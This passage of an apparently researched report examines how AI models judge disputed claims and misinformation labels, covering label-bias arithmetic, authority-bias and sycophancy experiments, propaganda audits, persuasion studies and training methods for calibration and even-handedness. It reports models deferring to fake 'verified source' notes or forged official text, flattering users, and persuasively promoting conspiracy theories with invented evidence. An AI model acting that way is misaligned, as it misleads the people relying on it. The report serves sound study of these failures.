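The study shows that unbiased enforcement could have produced the gap in suspensions, but not that it did. Nobody outside Twitter knows why the company suspended each account, and a link to an unreliable site can still lead to a true article. Mosleh's summary, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), accepts that the analysis does not rule out bias. It also quotes his co-author David Rand as saying that politically active Twitter users are not representative of Americans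 and that the finding applies to one period.

Renault and colleagues came closer to judging individual claims, because Community Notes contributors assess posts, not websites. Republicans had written 60% of the posts on which contributors proposed notes, and 70% of the posts whose notes reached helpful status. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans had written 2.3 times as many as Democrats, although the ratio fell as low as 1.7 with a different method of estimating users' politics. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with helpful notes. The number of Republicans on X doesn't explain the result, since Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample.

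A critic could say that Democrats write and rate most of the notes. Renault and colleagues reply that requiring agreement from both sides should then make the partisan gap smaller among published notes than among proposed ones, but it was larger. This reply is strong but not conclusive. The algorithm sets the midpoint of its viewpoint scale from the ratings it receives, so contributors who leaned heavily one way could shift it. The researchers also compared how many posts each side wrote, not how many people saw them, and popular posts attract more notes.

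Equal standards mean that a labeller is as likely to catch a false claim from one side as from the other, and as likely to mislabel a true one. Equal outcomes mean that both sides receive the same number of labels. In an invented example, a platform labels 50% of false posts and 1% of true ones, whoever wrote them:

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| False posts | 400 | 100 |
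| False posts labelled | 200 | 50 |
| True posts labelled by mistake | 96 | 99 |
| All labels | 296 | 149 |

Side A receives twice as many labels under identical standards. To give both sides 149 labels, the platform would have to apply a more lenient standard to side A, catching only 13% of its false posts while still catching half of side B's.

The totals can't show that the platform is fair, either. Suppose each side had written 250 false posts and the platform caught half of them. If it also mislabelled 1.75% of side A's true posts but only 0.25% of side B's, the totals would again be about 296 and 149, this time because of bias. Telling the two cases apart requires a sample of posts from each side, including posts without labels, and a check of which were false.

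Fact-checkers also need equal standards for choosing what to check. The Washington Post kept its database of false and misleading claims for all four years of Trump's first term, but ended its Biden database after 100 days. Comparing the two totals would be unfair to Trump even if every verdict were correct. Comparing each president's first 100 days is fairer because, as Markowitz and colleagues note, the Post used the same team and selection procedure for both. The Post still found substantially more false and misleading statements from Trump in that period.

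The same reasoning applies to an assistant that rejects 30 of 100 claims popular with Republicans and 15 of 100 popular with Democrats. If twice as many of the claims popular with Republicans are false, the assistant may be treating both parties alike. Training it to reject equal numbers would then make it accept some false claims popular with Republicans or reject some true ones popular with Democrats.

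## How well models judge disputed claims

A model's independent assessment of a claim is only as reliable as its judgement, which a single line in a prompt can distort. Most experiments on this problem use trivia, exam questions or plain falsehoods, so they are better at showing how models go wrong than how often a model would be right about a claim like the lab leak.

### A note from a "verified source"

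Authority bias is the tendency to agree with a source because of its status, even against better evidence. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and ended with a wrong answer. The note did not name the source or give a reason. In seven of the eight models, it flipped 45% to 88% of the answers that were correct without it.

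Sycophancy can produce the same wrong answer, but the pressure comes from the user. To compare the two, Kumar and Chopra also attributed the wrong answer to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of it. On a set of 1,024 questions, some models reacted very differently to the source and the user:

| Model | Rise in wrong answers after the source's note (percentage points) | Rise after the user's claim (percentage points) |
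|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

In the other three models, Qwen3.5 and two versions of OLMo, the user's claim had at least three-quarters of the effect of the note.

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 were barely swayed by a mistaken user but often gave in to a mistaken source, so a company can apparently fix one fault without fixing the other. Kumar and Chopra found more evidence of this inside three models whose weights anyone can download. They identified the pattern of internal activity that appeared when a source endorsed an answer, then removed that pattern. In GPT-OSS, this cut agreement with a wrong source by 78 percentage points and raised agreement with a wrong user by 8. In Qwen3.5, removing the corresponding pattern for users cut agreement with a wrong user by 42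 points, but with a wrong source by only 11.

Ignoring one confident sentence from a user is easier than holding out through an argument. Kumar and Chopra also tested models on dialogues in which a user repeats a false premise over several turns. People who dispute a label often argue this way. The five open models later gave in in 25% to 58% of the dialogues where they had first rejected the premise. The researchers did not run this test on GPT-5.4, Grok or Gemini.

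A model should defer to a source that is more accurate than it is, so a high flip rate isn't always a sign of bad judgement. GPT-5.4 got about 92% of the trivia questions right by itself, so it should switch for an independent source that is right 95% of the time, but not for one that is right 70% of the time. Kumar and Chopra counted only questions that the model had answered correctly, so in their test switching was always a mistake. The models' error was treating the word "verified", which anyone can type, as proof of a good track record.

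Gemini-3.1-Pro's result suggests that a model can learn to ignore such notes, although the researchers could extract an answer from only 77% of its responses. But a model that ignored every source would do just as well on this test, so Kumar and Chopra want future tests to check whether models also accept corrections from sources that are right. Their study is the most recent on authority bias, though later models may behave differently.

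### Rank, repetition and invented research

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine, and added a line in which a person, whose stated rank they varied, endorsed one of the answers. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer. When a board-certified physician did, it fell to 19%, and the model became more confident in its answers. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose to 92%.

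Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which normally work through a problem before answering, were about as susceptible as the others. That finding is weak, because the researchers read each model's choice from its output probabilities and apparently didn't let it reason first. On the maths questions, which had five options, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. All 11 models tested are also small and much less capable than current commercial ones.

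In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 older open models two conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, so that the models could not rely on memory. The models mostly preferred a government agency to a newspaper, and either of these to a private individual or a social media user. This ranking is a sensible starting point, but merely repeating the less credible source's information could reverse it.

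This is the mistake of counting copies as separate findings, and propagandists can easily exploit it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim.

Schuster and colleagues also added a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models still picked one of the two tables most of the time, though the prompt gave no way to tell which was right. This is a problem for neutrality as well as for independent assessment, because an assistant can't describe a question as open if it fails to detect that the evidence is inconclusive. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so current ones may abstain more often.

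Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested claims closer to the kind that people dispute. They gave 12 health claims to GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B. Four were clearly false, including one that childhood vaccines cause autism. Four exaggerated a real effect, and four were reasonable but too absolute, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day has "zero additional" benefit over 7,500. Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, then read a counter-claim. The counter-claims' attributed sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the WHO, and the invented research supporting them ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200.

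Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were nearly immune to persuasion on the clearly false claims. That conclusion depends heavily on their scoring. They number the sources and the types of evidence from 1 to 4, and divide each change in a model's rating by the product of the two numbers. If the WHO and a large trial, both numbered 4, move a model's rating by two points, the score is 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125, which looks close to zero. Before that division, attribution to the WHO moved all four models an average of one to two points towards the false claims. Two points is the distance from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

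In their main results, Qi and Lerman correct for the direction of the argument and find that the counter-claims persuaded the models, with no consistent backfire. An appendix describes the opposite effect for the absolute claims, with models resisting harder when the counter-claim came from the WHO. But the models seem to have mostly agreed with these claims at the start, so a drop in agreement means the counter-claim persuaded them. The experiment is small, and GPT-4o and Grok-3 are well out of date.

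These results should also concern people who want assistants to defer to official agencies. A deferring assistant is supposed to adopt what the WHO says, but the prompts in this experiment only claimed to report it. If an assistant follows any text that sounds official, someone can deceive it with a forged notice on a web page. The assistant needs to confirm that the agency made the statement, preferably on the agency's own site.

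Few researchers have tested how models react to an explicit fact-check label. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four small models that false headlines were "confirmed false" and measured the emotions that the models simulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "confident" 99.6% of the time with the label and 22% without it. The study did not measure the models' verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a mistaken label would change them.

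### Propaganda and conspiracy theories

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a test of chatbots that people were using in July 2026. NPR and its partner NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

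The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines. The chatbots' results are good evidence that current models can resist invented news stories, though 30 questions are too few to rank the companies.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the question's premise, and also reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not express doubt until the sixth paragraph. NPR was right not to count this as a debunk, because many readers would have stopped before then. But the same rule would also penalise a neutral answer that set out both sides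 before reaching a conclusion. That is fair for a fabricated story, but an assistant asked about the lab leak could be marked down for not opening with a verdict that nobody can yet give.

Chatbots with web access can also pick up falsehoods from the pages they read. In the second half of 2025, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from fact-checking articles (*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, 2025). Of the sources the researchers could rate for credibility, only 0.7% to 2.3% were unreliable, depending on the assistant. The share was generally higher for climate change and the war in Ukraine, and reached 4.6% for GPT-4o on the war.

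When an assistant cites many pages, even a low rate of disinformation sources can affect many chats. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat and included a disinformation site in 15% of its chats, compared with about six sources and 3.5% of chats for Perplexity. GPT-4o's share of unreliable sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user seemed to believe the claim. GPT-5's share was 0.4% in the 58 chats where it switched on extra reasoning and 2.2% in the rest. GPT-5 controlled when extra reasoning was used, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

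Companies have since updated these products, so the exact rates are out of date, but the method has a limit that also applies to newer products. Vykopal and colleagues took most of their credibility ratings from a media-rating site and classed other government websites as credible. By that standard, an assistant that relied on the CDC's new page about autism could get full marks for its choice of source.

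The assistants also had help from fact-checkers, and all but Qwen Chat cited at least one in 80% or more of their chats. Relying on a good fact-check is sensible, but it is closer to deferring to someone else's judgment than to assessing the claim independently, and no good fact-check exists in the first hours of a war. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, has found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

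Chatbots' answers about conspiracy theories have varied with the theory. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as a casually curious user in November 2024 and asked chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. The chatbots usually rebutted the claims that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks and that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They were more likely to express disapproval when a question was racist. They mostly avoided taking a position on the assassination of John F. Kennedy and often encouraged users to look into the conspiracy theories about it. Google's Gemini gave stock refusals to 36 questions, especially political ones.

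FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies concentrate their guardrails on topics that could embarrass them. That is plausible, but the training data may also have contained far more debunking of some theories than of others. The researchers treat the open-ended answers about Kennedy as a weakness, though they accept that real questions about his death remain. An assistant that is less certain about the Kennedy assassination than about Obama's birthplace may be better calibrated. The products in this audit are two years old, so it is weak evidence of how today's chatbots compare.

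### Tests that contain only false claims

None of these tests on propaganda and conspiracy theories can measure how well an assistant judges contested labels. The researchers drew nearly all their claims from lists that they or fact-checkers already considered false or unfounded, so an assistant could do very well by rejecting everything. Suppose one assistant rejects 95% of false claims and 40% of true ones, while another rejects 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. The first scores higher on a list of false claims, by 95% to 80%. But on 100 false claims and 100 true ones, the first gets 155 right and the second gets 175.

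A list of this kind also uses the issuer's verdicts as the answer key. That hardly matters for the Le Point story, because anyone can ask the magazine whether it published the article, but it matters a great deal when the issuer might be wrong. In March 2020, an assistant that said a laboratory accident was possible would have lost points on a test made from claims that newspapers had called debunked. An assistant that said vaccines don't cause autism would lose points on a test based on the CDC's current page. An assistant that deferred to the issuer would get a perfect score on either test.

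NewsGuard limits its regular audits to claims it considers "provably false". This makes the correct answers more certain, but leaves out most of the cases in which people reasonably dispute a label. A chatbot with a three-quarters success rate on fabricated news could easily do worse on disputed labels, since disputed claims tend to be harder to judge. To measure the difference, researchers would need a list that included labelled claims which later evidence supported.

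### Conversations that reduce belief

Several experiments suggest that a model's answers change what people believe, which makes its errors matter more. According to a summary by FitzGerald and colleagues, Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect lasted more than two months.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up experiments on why conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Researchers varied the model's instructions and how they presented it to participants, and found that relevant facts and evidence were the key ingredient. The conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

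Costello, Rabb and colleagues then tried the method when few facts were available, in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited American adults who already suspected a conspiracy, 472 after the first event and 1,042 after the second. Some talked to a model that argued against their theory, some read a list of known facts, and the rest talked to a model about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, arguing with the model reduced belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated chat and about 6 compared with the list. The researchers found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

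After the attack on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. In conversations about the attack, the model's replies contained less evidence than in those about older conspiracy theories, and more often included reminders of how little was known. This is useful for contested labels because it suggests an assistant can make people less sure of a bad theory without claiming to know what happened.

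The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. People who had argued with the model about the first attempt had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death found no clear effect on beliefs about a later church attack, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

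The comparison with the list of facts is some evidence against a strict form of neutrality. In a conversation, the model can respond to a person's own reason for believing a theory, whereas readers of a list must work out for themselves how the facts bear on it. But the researchers told the model to reduce belief. An assistant that tried to give an honest estimate might change people's minds less, which would sometimes be the right result.

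### Conversations that raise belief

Models can also persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model told to argue for or against it. GPT-4o, with its normal safeguards, raised belief by about 12 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by about 13 when it argued against.

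Some newer models were even more persuasive. When the researchers told them to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. The researchers had allowed the models to invent evidence, so these figures show how the models could affect belief if misused, rather than in ordinary use.

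People could not easily tell when a model was misleading them. Participants said GPT-4o made stronger arguments and gave them more new information when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. A second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims, reversed the damage at least in the short term, and participants then believed the theory less than they had at the start.

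Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of its promotion of conspiracy theories from about 12 points to 5, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective. But GPT-4o could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under this instruction, promotion raised belief by about 5 points. Checking each sentence of an assistant's answer is therefore not enough, because an answer made up entirely of true sentences can still leave the user with a false belief.

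This persuasiveness is a risk under all three positions on contested labels. An assistant that defers to an agency could be just as convincing when the agency is wrong, and one that claims to be neutral could sway people through its choice of facts. An assistant that assesses claims for itself could spread its own mistakes. In these experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so arguing against them nearly always moved people towards the truth. With a contested label, the model itself may be wrong. If it is 65% sure that the label is right, a good answer should leave the user about 65% sure too, even if the model could persuade them to be certain.

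## Training a model to be calibrated and non-partisan

A user who is certain that a label was wrong may not like an assistant that is 65% sure it was right. This is a problem for developers, who usually train assistants partly on what people like. In preference training, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. They then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores more highly. The reward model learns whatever the raters' preferred answers have in common, even if it has nothing to do with accuracy.

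### What raters reward

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. If answers that endorse the user's view tend to score well, reinforcement learning makes the assistant produce more of them. Training a model for warmth can also increase its agreement with false beliefs, according to work that Kumar and Chopra cite.

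*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction that stops preference training from increasing agreement with users and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. Any sycophancy the model had before this training would remain. Current models still adapt to a user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of users, and when a biography stated an ideology, every model's answers to political survey questions shifted towards it. The survey covered policy positions, so it doesn't show how much models change their factual claims to suit a user.

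Raters may also prefer confident answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a tendency for raters to score confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are correct. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, though it offers no experiment of its own. In 2020, such a rater would have preferred "the lab leak is a debunked conspiracy theory" to "an animal origin is more likely, but nobody has investigated the laboratory".

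Raters' politics can also influence their choices. Someone who thinks platforms were right to remove a post may prefer an answer that defends the removal, without noticing that it exaggerates the evidence. The choice of raters can make a large difference. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The study examined consistency, not party, but it suggests that a company can change what its model learns by deciding whose ratings to keep.

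### A political lean from training on facts

Rewarding a model for truth instead of popularity may not make it non-partisan. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

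The reward models favoured left-leaning statements about labour unions and renewable energy, but right-leaning ones about taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues found that the wording of the true and false statements probably explained the models' political lean for only one of the four collections, and they left the cause open. Developers therefore can't assume that training a model on non-political facts will make it non-partisan. The result doesn't show that either side is more often right about facts, because the left- and right-leaning statements expressed political views.

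Later research suggests that reward models inherit some of their values from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The same developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, but when they scored responses to a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love". A political lean in the original language model could survive preference training in the same way, although these aren't left-right differences.

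In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six training datasets and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The imbalance was greatest in the example answers and preference data that developers use after the initial training. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated at 0.88 with the positions the models took.

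Researchers disagree about when the lean appears. Ceron and colleagues found it in most models before any fine-tuning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three other families of models before and after fine-tuning and attributes the lean mainly to the fine-tuning. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) instead attributes it to an overlap between the aims of alignment training and left-leaning principles. The first two explanations could both be partly right. The word "inevitability" in the third paper's title is too strong, because developers can reverse at least some of the lean.

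*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes how further training reversed a model's political lean. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The original model was more receptive to left-wing users in debates. The Wikipedia version remained so, but the Grokipedia version became more receptive to right-wing users. A company can therefore use further training to correct a lean or to introduce one.

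### Methods and how far researchers have tried them

| Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that fit written character traits | Anthropic has used it since early 2024 |
| Rewarding consistent answers to matched left and right requests | Tried on one mid-sized model |
| Rewarding accurate statements of confidence | Tried on general knowledge and maths |
| Rewarding answers that people who usually disagree both find helpful | Proposed in 2025 |
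| Swapping the issuer's name while keeping the evidence the same | Proposal, with a related trial on exam questions |
| Attributing the same claim to opposite parties | Proposal, with a related trial on race and gender |
| Replaying past disputes with the evidence cut off at a date | Proposal |

### Character traits and matched requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives examples of the political traits the company trains its models to have. One is trying to answer questions so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers closer to these traits, so it learns to produce more of them. Anthropic calls the process experimental. It reports high scores for Claude on its own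 test of even-handedness but doesn't compare versions trained with and without the traits, so it is unclear how much the traits contributed.

These traits suit questions of value better than questions of fact. If a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 election, some readers will take an accurate "no" as proof that the assistant is liberal. A reward for being politically unidentifiable could then penalize the right answer. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, so the training has to put accuracy first when the two conflict.

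Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded consistency more directly in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Their test gives a model the same request about opposing subjects, such as criticising socialism and criticising capitalism. In training, a second AI model scored the answers to some prompts only on helpfulness. For other prompts, it compared the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, and gave the highest score to an answer midway between them. The researchers multiplied that score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer with almost no content received a low reward.

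Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the consistency of Qwen3-14B's framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistency and 76.3% for helpfulness. The final scores came from a different AI judge than the one used in training, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to write answers that the training judge scores highly.

The midpoint is a poor target for disputed facts, because an answer halfway between "fraud decided the election" and "it did not" is false balance. Phan and colleagues say that their method changes only the contested part of an answer and leaves consensus positions alone. But people who dispute a label often dispute whether there is a consensus, so a developer would have to decide whether there is one before applying the reward. The researchers also acknowledge that if the sample answers lean one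 way, the model will learn to treat that lean as balanced.

### Rewards for calibration

Developers usually train a model on questions with known answers by giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages overconfidence, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Developers can instead reward honest confidence by using the Brier score, the squared error between a stated probability and the outcome.

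Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence in each answer and subtracted the Brier score from its usual reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − Brier score

Suppose a model says that a label was right, and answers like this one are correct 70% of the time. If it states 95% confidence, its Brier score is 0.0025 when it is right and 0.9025 when it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

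| Stated confidence | Usual reward, on average | Brier score, on average | New reward, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Under the usual reward, the model gains nothing by reporting its uncertainty. Under the new one, it maximizes its expected reward by stating 70% confidence. The model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, but its total reward would be 0 instead of an average of 0.49. A calibrated model whose answer has a probability p of being right receives p² on average, so it should still choose the answer most likely to be correct.

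Damani and colleagues tested this on questions that require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing, a little like someone judging a new virus from the first few reports. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

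On six other sets of questions not used in training, the error averaged 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 after ordinary training. That is a large improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 percentage points could easily say "almost certainly" when it should say "probably". None of these questions involved a political dispute. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons, but its reward still depends on knowing the correct answer.

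### Feedback from people who usually disagree

Some disputed claims have no agreed answer to train on, but developers can still ask people on both sides whether an answer is helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training models to write notes for Community Notes, which publishes a note when people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X.

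In one proposal, a reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The system would combine these predictions to estimate the note's helpfulness score and use that estimate as the reward. Human raters would still decide which notes X published.

Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write notes that sound neutral and persuasive but are inaccurate. It might also settle on a bland style that nobody objects to. They suggest rewarding some variety in style and research, which might make the notes less bland but wouldn't make them more accurate.

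Fairness ratings from Republicans and Democrats are probably more useful for training an assistant's wording than its verdicts. Suppose the evidence makes a label 80% likely to be right. Developers could fix that figure in advance, have the model write several answers that convey it, and reward the one that raters from both parties find fair. The model might learn to admit an agency's past mistakes early in the answer, or to avoid the word "misinformation". It would not be rewarded for moving the figure towards what the raters believe.

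### Data about issuers and parties

None of these rewards directly teaches a model how much weight to give an issuer's name. Developers could teach this with pairs of examples that contain the same evidence and differ only in the issuer. If a prompt includes the complete results of several good drug trials, the model's confidence should barely change when the verdict comes from the CDC instead of a foreign ministry. It should change much more if the prompt contains only the verdict, because most of the evidence is then the issuer's record.

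*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial, which added lines such as "90% of people choose X" to exam questions with two possible answers. The crowd was right half the time, so following it gave the model no advantage. The model earned a reward for correct answers, a bonus for resisting a wrong crowd and a penalty for following one. It got no bonus for agreeing with a crowd that was right, since that might have taught it to follow crowds.

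Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 70.1% to 83.3% when the crowd was wrong. On appeals to experts, which the training had not included, accuracy rose only from 73.1% to 75.6%. The researchers also trained a version of the model to imitate sample answers. That version used phrases about thinking independently in 89% of its sampled answers, but brought in relevant knowledge of the subject in only 12%.

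Disinformation labels need a different mix of training examples. A model should ignore a crowd that is right half the time on two-option questions, but most agencies do much better than that. A developer could invent issuers with known records, such as one that was right about 90 of 100 similar claims and another that was right about 60. It could then generate disputes that match those records, with answers it already knows, and reward the model using the Brier score. It is unclear whether the model would apply the lesson to a real agency.

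Developers could treat political parties similarly by attributing the same claim about crime figures to a Democratic senator in one prompt and a Republican in another. If both prompts include the official figures, the model should reach the same verdict. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training with race and gender in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the quality gap between matched prompts.

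Because a reward model may score the same answer differently depending on whom the prompt describes, Demir and colleagues used one method that rewrote each answer to fit the matching prompt, so that they could compare both answers under the same prompt. They then penalised any gap between the average scores. Their methods reduced the differences without making the answers worse. They had also marked which of their roughly 2,500 prompt pairs should produce different answers, because a person's sex matters to some medical questions. A political version would need the same step, because a senator's party is relevant evidence when the senator admits something that damages that party.

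Training can also create unintended bias towards certain speakers. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, gave models claims that PolitiFact had checked and varied the job of the person posting them. Tülu-3, an openly published training recipe, made models slightly more doubtful of people in service and manual jobs, by less than one percentage point. Neither Meta's own training of the same base model nor seven commercial models tested in October 2026 showed this effect. The effect is tiny, but a developer that changes its training recipe should check again for similar biases, including bias based on the speaker's political party.

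Another proposal is to train on past disputes. The developer would give a model only the documents available on a certain date, ask for the probability that a disputed claim is true, and score the answer against what people know now. The same design can serve as an audit. The developer would need many cases, because a single outcome can reward overconfidence. Suppose 20 drugs look promising in early studies and 3 turn out to work. A model that gives each drug a 15% chance has an average Brier score of 0.128. One that gives each a 1% chance does better on the 17 failures but averages a worse 0.147, because it is badly wrong about the other three.

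The model also must not already know how the dispute ended, so the developer would need an older model or a dispute that ended after the model's training cutoff.

### How this training can go wrong

A model can easily look fair by hedging everything. Phan and colleagues found that rewarding balanced framing alone pushes a model towards refusals and caveats, while rewarding helpfulness alone pushes it towards adopting whatever view the prompt favours. When they tested Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness with Claude models, the framing became more consistent, but helpfulness fell at roughly the same rate.

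The Brier score discourages a model from answering "50%" to everything. If the evidence supports 95% confidence, a model that states 95% earns about 0.90 on average and one that states 50% earns 0.70. But a model could state the right number and still obscure it with caveats, so developers also need to reward clear wording. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reduced reward models' preferences for vague answers and jargon by giving them extra examples designed to counter those preferences.

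Balanced answers may also hide a lean that training has not removed. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B in a partisan direction. This made the model's text on political topics partisan before fine-tuning, but the text stayed balanced after fine-tuning, even though the internal activity shifted by the same amount. Users benefit from the balanced text, but the lean might reappear in answers to kinds of requests that the training did not cover.

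Developers who teach a model that officials make mistakes risk making it contrarian. A model trained mostly on famous official errors, such as the early dismissal of a laboratory accident, could learn to treat an official disinformation label as a sign that a claim is true. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on examples in which the crowd was wrong, it resisted wrong crowds very well. But it also began to move away from crowds that were right, and the share of its answers that stayed the same with a correct crowd fell from 90% to 71%.

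Training a model only on claims that fact-checkers have already rejected teaches it to trust any label that looks official, because the issuer is right in every example. An equal mix of correct and mistaken labels would instead teach it that labels carry no information. If an issuer's labels on similar claims are right 89% of the time, about 89% of the examples from that issuer should be correct labels. Estimating that figure requires a fair sample of the issuer's work, and few such samples exist.

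Disputed claims with an agreed answer are also scarce, and those that exist are probably easier than average, so a model that is well calibrated on them may not be well calibrated on open disputes. Developers can add invented cases and non-political questions with missing evidence, but they should be cautious about how well this training carries over, because Damani and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. When an assistant answers a question that is still open, it should tell users that nobody has been able to check its confidence on such questions.

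## Auditing the answers and those who control them

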